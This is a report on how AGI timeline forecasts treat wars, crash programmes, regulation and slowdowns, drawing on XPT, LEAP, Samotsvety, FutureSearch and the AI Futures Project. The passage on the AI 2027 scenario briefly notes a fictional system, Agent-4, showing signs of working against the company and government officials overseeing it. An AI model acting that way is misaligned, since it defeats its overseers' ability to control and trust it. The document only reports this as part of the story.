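| Group | Advanced AI: median year (90% range) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
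|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the first question, and only five answered the second. Although both groups heard the same sorts of argument during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%.

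### The reasons for earlier and later dates

Hadshar collected the teams' arguments from the two AGI questions and several related ones, such as how large training runs would become. The scaling laws in the table are patterns in how AI models improve as developers use more computation and data.

| Kind of reason | For an earlier date | For a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Events | War starts an AI arms race | War slows AI down; people deliberately slow AI down; a catastrophe interrupts progress; the economy slumps; people attack AI systems |
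| Technical | Recent progress is impressive; scaling laws may hold; quantum computers or other new technology may help | Scaling laws may fail, so AI needs new breakthroughs; there may be unforeseen obstacles; AI that does many different things is hard to build; the last part may be the hardest; training data may run short; current trends may not last |
| Other people's forecasts | AI has reached milestones sooner than experts predicted; Cotra, Karnofsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus users give fairly early dates | Forecasters have a poor record on advanced AI; Kurzweil and others have been wrong; Metaculus users are too optimistic about AI |
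| Other | None | We may live in a simulation that prevents AGI |

Excluding other people's forecasts and the simulation, the reasons for a later date are five events and six technical problems, while those for an earlier date are one event and three technical arguments. Government crash programmes are missing unless the arms race covers them, and no team is quoted as naming a pandemic, although the tournament took place during one.

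Both entries about war come from a single sentence by one of the nine teams Hadshar quotes. The team wrote that wars might halt progress but that "this reasoning could also be used for accelerating development". It didn't say which effect it expected to be larger.

Some of the other events have even less support. Hadshar supports an economic slump with a quotation about existential risks, slow science and unknown theoretical obstacles. The quotation doesn't mention the economy, and Hadshar also uses it to support two other entries. On deliberate slowdowns, one team mentioned laws or public opposition "if fears mount", but it was answering a question about the size of training runs. The team that worried about attacks gave the most detail. It expected states, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners to target AI systems by corrupting their training data or sabotaging the buildings that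 house them.

Catastrophe is the only factor whose probability changes a forecast. The tournament asked for the year by which advanced AI was 95% likely, and one team reported a forecast of "never" on the grounds that the long-run chance of human extinction was above 5%. Anyone who believes that has to answer "never", because it leaves less than a 95% chance that advanced AI ever arrives. The median superforecaster answered 2120, which leaves at most a 5% chance for extinction, permanent bans and AGI turning out to be impossible combined.

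Another team came close to estimating the size of a delay. It said the most likely reason for AGI not to arrive by 2050 or later was a catastrophe that sets humanity back "by years or decades". But the team was defending forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, so the possibility of a catastrophe did not lower its forecast for 2050.

The tournament did ask for the probabilities of disasters, in separate questions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 as 4%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Even if every such war ruled out AGI, this would lower a forecast for 2100 by at most four percentage points. A war over Taiwan could kill far fewer people and still destroy the chip factories there, so the 4% is little help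 in estimating the risk of the disruption that matters most to forecasts for the next decade.

Slow trends affected the superforecasters' dates much more than any event could have. The institute put their forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and left the rest unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected computation to get cheaper more slowly and spending on training runs to grow more slowly. When the institute published this comparison, the price of computation was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

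### How much a list of reasons can tell us

A reason reaches a list like this only if a forecaster thinks of it and writes it down, the team includes it in its rationale, and somebody chooses it for the summary. An entry may represent one person's passing thought or the main worry of fifty people. Sorting the entries is also error-prone, and Hadshar notes that some arguments for early AGI had been tagged as arguments for lower forecasts.

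The imbalance between five delaying events and one accelerating event may also come from the way people argue. Someone who expects AGI soon can point to the trend without invoking a crash programme, while someone who expects it late has to explain why the trend will fail, and a war is an easy explanation. The forecasters may therefore have thought about accelerating events less often than delaying ones without judging them less likely.

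A rationale is good evidence that someone thought of a factor. Measuring how much the factor mattered would require the same person's forecast with and without it, which almost none of the tournament's published rationales provide.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel has 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the researchers analysed 1.7 million words of rationales.

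One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues report the answers as probabilities, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. But someone certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 25% for rapid if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

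The main reasons experts gave for expecting rapid progress were steady gains from larger models, METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Their reasons for expecting slower progress were poor training data, the cost of computation, limited energy and the need for a different kind of AI. All seven are technical or economic. Nobody in Murphy and colleagues' summary of this question cites a war, a pandemic or a depression as a factor in either direction.

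Events do turn up in the answers to narrower questions, and there they work in both directions:

- Some experts who forecast high electricity use expected rivalry with China to turn into a race to build power supplies for AI.
- Some who forecast low investment expected an AI bubble to burst, as the dot-com bubble did in 2000.
- One expert who doubted that AI would have a large impact pointed to regulation as well as physical bottlenecks.
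- Several who forecast faster drug development noted that regulators can approve medicines much more quickly in a crisis.

The drug example is about how quickly an AI-designed medicine reaches patients, not when AGI arrives. But it is one of the few places where a forecaster considers that an emergency might remove an obstacle.

The investment forecasts give a rough idea of how seriously the experts took the bubble. Private AI investment was about $130 billion in 2024 by the survey's measure. The median expert expected $260 billion in 2030, with a 25% chance of $175 billion or less. This implies a less than 25% chance of a crash that leaves investment below its 2024 level in 2030. A crash that is over before 2030 could be more likely than that, and the survey didn't ask how a crash would affect AI capabilities.

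AI speeding up its own development is the only accelerating factor given both a probability and a size, though the figures come from a separate pilot study. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the study, in which participants estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in a two-year period within the next few years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

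This would triple the pace of progress, so someone who thinks AGI is six years away at the usual pace would expect it four years sooner. A 20% chance of saving four years shortens the expected timeline by almost ten months, and an 8% chance shortens it by about four months. The 2022 rationales don't give enough information about any of their events for even this simple calculation.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made by a panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is around 2057 if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The remaining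 20% chance, that most panellists would not agree by 2100, covers technical failure, a permanent ban, a catastrophe and disagreement within the panel.

The same survey asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's published highlights include only the dates. The panel's next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model and how likely a catastrophe is to kill more than 10% of the world's population. The panel forecast these events as risks, not as influences on the date of AGI.

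### Samotsvety's allowance for Taiwan

Samotsvety comes closer than the institute's projects to stating how a war would change its forecast. The team has a strong record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that are settled within a year. In January 2023, eight of its forecasters estimated when AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the AI from a well-informed person. On average, they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and the average of their median years was 2041 (Samotsvety, 2023).

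They said they had begun to think about progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown and of a war between China and Taiwan. In a footnote to the 2030 figure, they estimated that AGI by 2030 would be "roughly 20% more likely" without a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, though they called this highly uncertain.

If 20% is a relative increase, the chance without trouble over Taiwan is 1.2 × 31%, or about 37%. The footnote doesn't give the chance of trouble, but the two figures limit what it could be:

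31% = 37% × P(no trouble) + P(AGI by 2030, given trouble) × P(trouble).

| Chance of a blockade or invasion in time to matter | Implied chance of AGI by 2030 if it happens |
|---|---|
| 17% | about 0% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 40% | 22% |

The forecasters must have thought the chance of trouble was at least 17%, because otherwise even a war that ruled out AGI by 2030 would not lower the forecast enough. If they meant 20 percentage points, the chance would have to be at least 39%, so it is more plausible that they meant a relative 20%. Each implied figure is a net effect, so it would include the effect of any crash programme that a crisis set off. Samotsvety evidently expected the damage to outweigh this, at least before 2030.

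The team's allowance for a war is a rare case of a named event changing a published forecast by a stated amount and in a stated direction, though the change is modest. The team had previously given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. They now gave almost the same probability for a date about 12 years earlier, even after allowing for a war. They attributed the change to more time spent on the arguments, more direct reasoning about AI progress, and experience with the latest AI systems. They also mentioned Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI, which could speed up AI, but they named no accelerating event on the scale of a mobilization.

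Two of the eight forecasters also allowed for permanent catastrophe. They put the chance that AGI would ever arrive at 80% to 90%, so they could not name a year by which it was 90% likely. One of them gave a 78% chance of AGI by 2100, leaving a 22% chance that it would not arrive by then. Catastrophe accounted for between 10 and 20 of those 22 percentage points, so this forecaster had little doubt that people could build AGI this century if civilisation survived.

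### FutureSearch's three brakes

In April 2025, forecasters at the company FutureSearch adapted the models behind AI 2027 and published their own date for a superhuman coder beside those of the scenario's authors. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. FutureSearch's median was later because its forecasters expected bottlenecks in research, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives that median as 2032, though it also appears as 2033.

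Commercial incentives could slow research if companies put their staff and chips into selling products, although sales can also pay for more chips. Government intervention could slow research through restrictions or speed it up through subsidies. FutureSearch's review counts these factors as delays but gives no separate probability or number of years for any of them.

A year later, one of the forecasters reviewed what had happened. The American government had intervened. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands, the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. A judge blocked the declaration. OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected and expanded its own contract.

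None of this visibly slowed AI down. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. The reviewer still thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction were real, but doubted they would slow development very much, and moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. That put it about five years away, down from about seven in April 2025.

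FutureSearch was right to expect government intervention but probably overestimated its effect. If the forecasters had estimated in 2025 how much each delaying factor would slow progress, the review could have shown which estimate was too large. Without those estimates, nobody can tell how much of the original gap between FutureSearch's forecast and AI 2027's was due to government intervention.

FutureSearch and Samotsvety are not fully independent sources. Tolga Bilge worked on both forecasts, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, also contributed to Samotsvety's. Several teams may mention the same risk because the same few people have been discussing it.

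### Which factors did forecasters get wrong in 2025?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to answer 14% of a set of hard problems correctly in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

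People who already expected rapid progress made different mistakes. Epoch AI checked 421 people's predictions for 2025 from a survey by the website AI Digest. Their median forecasts were very close on two of the five benchmarks, and their larger errors were about how customers, companies and the public would respond to AI.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
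| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 62% | 82% |

Revenue, a possible accelerating factor, grew almost fivefold in a year, but many respondents had extrapolated from earlier two- or threefold growth. Respondents overestimated public concern, a possible delaying factor because worried voters may demand regulation. They underestimated Cybench scores, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might bring more scrutiny. In all three cases, they expected more resistance to AI, or less demand for it, than there was.

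The forecasters didn't err in the same direction on every question. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, their median forecast of 88% was too high, as the best model scored about 81%. Their rationales explain only part of the errors. Only 33 of the 421 forecasters explained their revenue forecasts, and 22 of those explanations were too vague for Epoch AI to tell whether the forecaster had understood which measure of revenue the question referred to.

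No war over Taiwan began in 2025 and no government banned large training runs, so we can't use these results to judge whether forecasters give such events the right weight. The results are relevant to the milder delaying factors FutureSearch had in mind, because commercial success and public concern both changed in 2025, and both were more favourable to fast AI development than the median respondent had predicted.

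## What do the AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust for outside their models?

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, publishes both its models' dates and its forecasters' own dates. The two differ because the forecasters adjust for what the models leave out. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. He did not list a war, a pandemic, a new law or a state crash programme among his main reasons. Since August 2026, the group has explicitly excluded deliberate slowdowns from its forecasts.

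### The April 2025 forecast

In *Timelines Forecast*, written to accompany AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. By their definition, a company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

They used two models. The simpler one extends the trend in AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, which METR measures by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025, the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon doubled every four and a half months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, or 16 more doublings. At a steady pace, those would take about six years,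 until 2031. He thought it just as likely that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which would shorten the total to about three years.

The second model starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks. It then adds time for AI to learn skills the benchmark does not test, such as working on very large programs or working without an automatic score.

Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly assumed no large-scale catastrophe (their examples were a solar flare, a pandemic and nuclear war), no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. This list is much clearer than the surveys' clause about scientific activity, and its last item covers the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Everything they excluded would delay AI, and the list doesn't mention a crash programme to speed AI up, although neither model includes one.

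The second model includes some gradual delays. Lifland and Jurkovic expected companies to find it harder to keep increasing their investment, so they halved the growth of computing power from 2029. They made a similar reduction to the growth in the number of human researchers from about 2028.

They then adjusted the results for factors outside the models, giving "geopolitics and macroeconomics" as examples.

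| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmark model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | not given | 2032 | 2033 |

The adjustment added one to three years, but the forecasters did not say how much of it was for geopolitics. The whole forecast also opens with the assumption about catastrophes, so it is unclear whether the last column allows for a war or only for milder trouble, such as a trade dispute. Lifland later attributed his own adjustment to "unknown unknowns", which suggests that geopolitics accounted for little of it.

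### How the December 2025 model reaches a date

The AI Futures Model also starts from time horizons. A team member explained in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the model uses them only to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The forecaster plots past time horizons against effective compute instead of dates, and extends the line to the horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. Lifland put that horizon at about 125 years of human work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting with him, thought this far too high and chose a lower figure.

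The model then calculates when a company will reach the required level:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency,

growth rate of software efficiency = research taste × experiment throughput ÷ (software efficiency)^β.

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput depends on how much coding gets done and how many chips are available to run experiments. The number β represents how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

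The forecasters expect AI to speed up progress by doing more of the coding and, later, by having better research taste. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy. They run many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, basing some on data and the rest on guesswork.

A loss of chips would reduce both training compute and the rate of experiments. One of the model's settings is how much research would slow if a company had a tenth as many chips for experiments. It is meant to capture how much research depends on chips, but a user could also use it to estimate the effect of a blockade.

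A commenter questioned whether progress depends so closely on investment. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily over time even though spending did not, so the commenter argued that extending a straight trend line over time would predict AI progress better than a model of slowing investment. Someone replied that if a massive fall in investment would break the trend, a moderate fall should at least slow it. If the commenter is right, a mild chip shortage might hardly affect the AGI date, but both expected a complete stop to matter.

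### Lifland's adjustments

According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland adjusted the model's forecast in December 2025 to put coding automation later. He also expected a faster "takeoff", the period between coding automation and superintelligence, than the model forecast.

| Lifland's forecast | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for an Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
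| Date by which an Automated Coder is 90% likely | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of superintelligence within one year of an Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

He chose the later date mainly because the model might contain errors nobody had noticed. He had good reason to allow for this after the April 2025 forecast. In May 2025, he improved that forecast's treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the time-horizon model's median 13 months later. The group then found a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would speed up research, and correcting it would have moved a median about nine months later. He made a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

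Lifland's other reason for the adjustment was that he thought companies might struggle to produce enough training data. In the model, this data improves in step with algorithms. When a commenter raised the difficulty of creating very long tasks, Lifland replied that he had allowed for it partly in this adjustment and partly in one of the model's settings. When a factor is split this way, readers can't work out its full weight from the gap between the model's date and his own.

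Lifland listed all the adjustments he had considered in a separate supplement, but the group later acknowledged that its forecasters had not thought much about non-technical slowdowns, even if its supporting documents implied otherwise. In the announcement, neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo cites war, a pandemic, regulation or mobilization as a reason for changing a date, and neither estimates how likely any of these is or how much it would shift the date.

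A rough calculation suggests that a war over Taiwan deserved at least a mention. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites, among other figures, a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030 and a 20-month delay. Multiplying the two gives an expected delay of about seven months, more than a third of Lifland's whole adjustment. That estimate is probably too high for the 20-month scenario, because software would keep improving during the shortage, but the essay also cites a far worse one.

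Lifland's adjustments to takeoff are a rare case of a forecaster quantifying accelerating factors outside a model. His first main reason was that AI could help design and build chips and automate the wider economy, none of which the model includes. These changes take longer than improvements in software, but he thought they might make a substantial difference within a year. His second was that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer chips. He expected unknown errors to make takeoff slower, as with the date for coding, but thought the reasons for a faster takeoff were stronger.

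According to a reader who had discussed the model with the group, the median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was about five years in the model with Lifland's settings, but two years in his final view. He thus shortened takeoff by about three years, while moving coding automation about a year and a half later. Medians do not add up exactly, but the net effect is probably an earlier date for superintelligence.

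Both of his reasons for a faster takeoff are feedback loops, rather than events like a government deciding to pay for chip factories. Governments could also matter more in this period than before it, because an AI that has replaced a company's programmers is hard to ignore. They might restrict the company, take it over or give it more money. In the announcement, the chance of takeoff within three years rises by 17 percentage points, with no adjustment for any of these responses.

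### Kokotajlo's adjustments

Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range around it. He gave a 9% chance that AI progress would become extremely rapid by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

He listed his reasons at length. For an earlier date:

- His intuition was that coding automation was less than five years away, and he thought his intuitions had a good record.
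- He had private information that pointed towards a shorter timeline.
- Progress on METR's tasks and other benchmarks had sped up since 2024.

For a later date:

- He thought it wise to err on the side of caution, as Lifland had.
- The recent speed-up might be temporary. Companies had rapidly increased the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, and could not keep doing so at that pace.
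- AI might still be far from human level at learning continually and learning from few examples.

Kokotajlo also compared the model with simpler methods. If time horizons grew at a constant exponential rate, his date for an Automated Coder would be five years later, in 2034. If they grew at the faster rate seen since 2024, the date would be 2030, even without further acceleration. A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it is as large as most of the world economy, which gives a date in the early 2030s.

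Every item here concerns the technology or the method of forecasting it. Wars and bans could be included only in the general uncertainty. The later part of the range leaves little room for them, because the 6% chance of no AGI by 2050 has to cover lasting bans, ruinous wars and failures of the technology. Shorter disruptions could account for some of the probability he moved to the years before 2050, but he did not say so.

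Two ways of extending METR's trend give dates five years apart, 2029 and 2034, which helps to explain where the group puts its effort. A forecaster may reasonably try to settle that technical question before estimating the effect of a blockade. A blockade could still be important, because it could delay AI under either trend.

### The 2026 updates

The group's dates moved later over 2025. By January 2026, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029, according to FutureSearch. About three months after releasing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount.

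In August the group added two alternatives to time horizons for estimating what an Automated Coder requires: AI company revenue and "coding uplift", which is how much faster engineers work with AI. The group came to prefer uplift because it is much clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

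Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date. He then moved his median one month earlier because AI progress seemed to be about 75% as fast as in AI 2027, a pace that would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland again cited model errors and data as his main reasons for a later date.

Brendan Halstead thought the model's inputs might be too low, because he had become more optimistic about spending on AI since December. But he thought that making AI reliable and honest enough to trust with the work might become the bottleneck, and he allowed for unknown problems. He lowered his probability for January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

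His changes to takeoff were unusually explicit. He gave each simulation a randomly chosen maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to account for AI that speeds up chip design and production. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months, to account for research steps that can't be sped up.

A forecaster could treat a war in the same way. They could choose the share of simulations in which a war begins, pick a random starting date for each, and remove most of the supply of new chips for a few years. In another share of simulations, they could raise investment to represent a crash programme. These inputs would be guesses, but readers could see and change them, as they can with the model's other guesses.

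### What the condition of maximum speed excludes

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defined the adjusted forecasts as predictions of "what will happen in the world". Under that definition, the forecasts should have allowed for wars, laws and voluntary pauses. In August, the group replaced the definition, making the forecasts conditional on AI development "going as fast as is technically feasible", and edited its supporting documents to match.

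This condition clearly excludes government intervention to slow AI down. It presumably also excludes companies agreeing to pause, or one company holding back a system because it seems dangerous. A blockade of Taiwan is again a doubtful case, because companies might still be developing AI as fast as the remaining chips allowed. But the group introduced the condition while discussing non-technical slowdowns in general, which certainly include a blockade.

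The condition also describes the fast end of the range poorly. A government that spent wartime sums on chip factories and power stations could probably speed up AI progress beyond what the companies can manage, and such an effort is technically possible. The forecasters did not assume one. Their model uses ordinary projections of computing power and staff, with growth slowing over time. A crash programme could therefore make progress faster than the forecast, even though the forecast supposedly assumes the fastest feasible pace.

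In August, the group gave a conditional forecast but no unconditional one, because it thought a forecast of the technically feasible date would be more informative than an attempt to estimate the chances of various slowdowns. A conditional forecast is useful to a government deciding whether to restrict AI, because the government needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. Setting aside wars and pandemics makes less sense, since a government cannot simply choose to avoid them, and the conditional forecast does not help someone who wants to know when to expect AGI.

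Adopting the condition seems to have changed the dates very little. In August the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before, and at least some of that change came from new evidence. Removing a large allowance for slowdowns should have made the forecasts noticeably earlier, so any allowance in the previous forecasts was probably small. That fits the forecasters' statement that they had hardly considered slowdowns.

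The AI Futures Project does study slowdowns in other ways. Since August, its model has explicitly simulated the training of the leading AI system, partly so that the group can estimate the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI. The group also marks the timelines of five plans from its scenario AI 2040 beside its forecasts of coding automation. This work can show how long a policy would delay AI, but readers still need to know how likely the policy is to be adopted.

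Halstead's estimate of a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing deliberate pacing, and an agreement could noticeably change the overall probability. If, for illustration, a slowdown before January 2030 had a 30% chance of happening and would halve the probability, the overall chance would be 60% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or 51%. If the chance of a slowdown were 50%, the overall chance would be 45%, and the median would move past January 2030.

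## What role do wars and governments play in narrative scenarios?

A narrative scenario tells one story, so a war either breaks out in it or doesn't, and readers seldom learn how likely the writer thought it was. A forecaster who runs a model thousands of times can instead put a war in 10% of the runs. AI 2027, the best-known scenario, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Governments steal, sabotage and requisition AI in the story, but nobody invades Taiwan, and almost everything the governments do is a reaction to AI.

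### Why the likeliest story is too calm

The preface to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the scenario "one of many possible futures" but gives predictive accuracy as the goal. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained how the writers combined the two. They thought nobody had written a realistic account of how superintelligence might arrive, and that a concrete one would give people something to argue with. They made it as plausible as they could for its level of detail. On the large questions, such as how far governments would get involved, they mostly chose what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable.

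A scenario that always chose the most likely event would leave out too much. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any one month, probably nothing extraordinary will happen, but over the 33 months from AI 2027's publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. The writers tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have gone further, although each extra event would have given critics something improbable to attack.

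*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports betting odds of 22% that China invades Taiwan by the end of 2027. At those odds, a scenario writer who always picked the likelier outcome would leave the invasion out.

The choice of a fast timeline also affects which events belong in the story. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would be at least this fast.

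Fast futures contain fewer delays and more accelerants than futures in general. Suppose, for illustration, that superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving by some early date, that a war would halve this to 10%, and that a crash programme would double it to 40%. Give the war and the crash programme a 20% chance each, and consider them separately. Among the futures in which AI arrives by the early date, the shares are then:

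war: (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 11%

crash programme: (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 33%.

War and a government crash programme were equally likely to begin with, but the crash programme is three times as common as war in the fast futures. A scenario with a lot of state support and no wars may therefore be quite realistic for a fast future. It is weak evidence that its writers think mobilization is more likely than war.

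### What governments do in AI 2027

The table lists the main government actions that affect the pace of AI, or could have, in the *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Agent-2 and Agent-4 are successive OpenBrain systems.

| Date in the story | Event | Who acts, and why | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid 2026 | China begins merging its AI research and sends over 80% of new chips to one site | China's leaders, who fear losing the AI race | Speeds up DeepCent |
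| Mid 2026, August 2027 | Chinese officials discuss attacking or blockading Taiwan | Party hawks, because America has more chips | None, because nobody does it |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon buys more of OpenBrain's services | Military officials, who want help with hacking, data analysis and research | Little, because procurement is slow |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system | China's leaders, once they see how capable it is | Speeds up DeepCent |
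| From February 2027 | America sabotages DeepCent | The president, in retaliation for the theft | Little at first; in the slowdown ending, slows DeepCent by 25% and later 40% |
| August 2027 | America tightens its limits on chip exports | The White House, to keep its lead | Slows DeepCent |
| October 2027 | A committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 | Company and government officials, after signs that Agent-4 is working against them | Slows OpenBrain in one of the two endings |
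| November 2027, slowdown ending only | The government has rival companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain | The president, to protect the lead | Raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% |

Every event in the table is a response to AI, and most affect which country is ahead more than when powerful AI first arrives. OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 with hardly any help from the state. China's programme supports a company that starts about six months behind, and the stolen weights help it narrow the gap to within two months by August 2027.

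The theft may matter most for Washington's decision about whether to pause. When OpenBrain's safety researchers ask to stop using Agent-4, the main argument against them is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The theft narrows that gap, which makes an American pause less likely and so could indirectly speed up the leading project.

The AI Futures Project's writers deliberately had governments step in late. In *About Us*, the group considers major government intervention unlikely before somebody automates the work of a research engineer, but expects governments to consider extreme moves after that. If this is right, governments can change when superintelligence arrives but have little influence on when an automated coder does.

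The transfer of computing power in November 2027 is the story's largest American mobilization before superintelligence. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies. This leaves OpenBrain with two and a half times as much computing power as before. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that increase equals about five months of growth. The government can do this only once because the transfer creates no new chips.

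### A slowdown of four months

The story's two endings depend on the committee's vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 against it. The company eventually shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent system, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. A successor matches Agent-4's October abilities in January 2028, and superintelligence arrives that April.

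The deliberate slowdown therefore causes a delay of about four months. The delay might have been longer without the extra computing power, since the same ending includes both the pause and the mobilization.

Lifland told AXRP that the writers wanted a second ending partly to work out what success would look like, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem too sure of themselves. They also tried to write a longer slowdown, in case a few months was not enough to make AI safe, but gave up because they could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. This suggests that in 2025 they thought a long pause was unlikely, though they did not give a probability.

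### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had given governments a similar role in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He expected the American government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once officials grasped what the companies were building.

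In his account, too, the government responds late to AI. Private companies do most of the work of reaching AGI, so the state project mainly affects what happens afterward. He also warns that China could steal the companies' secrets and that competition over superintelligence could lead to war.

### AI 2040 and a delay of ten years

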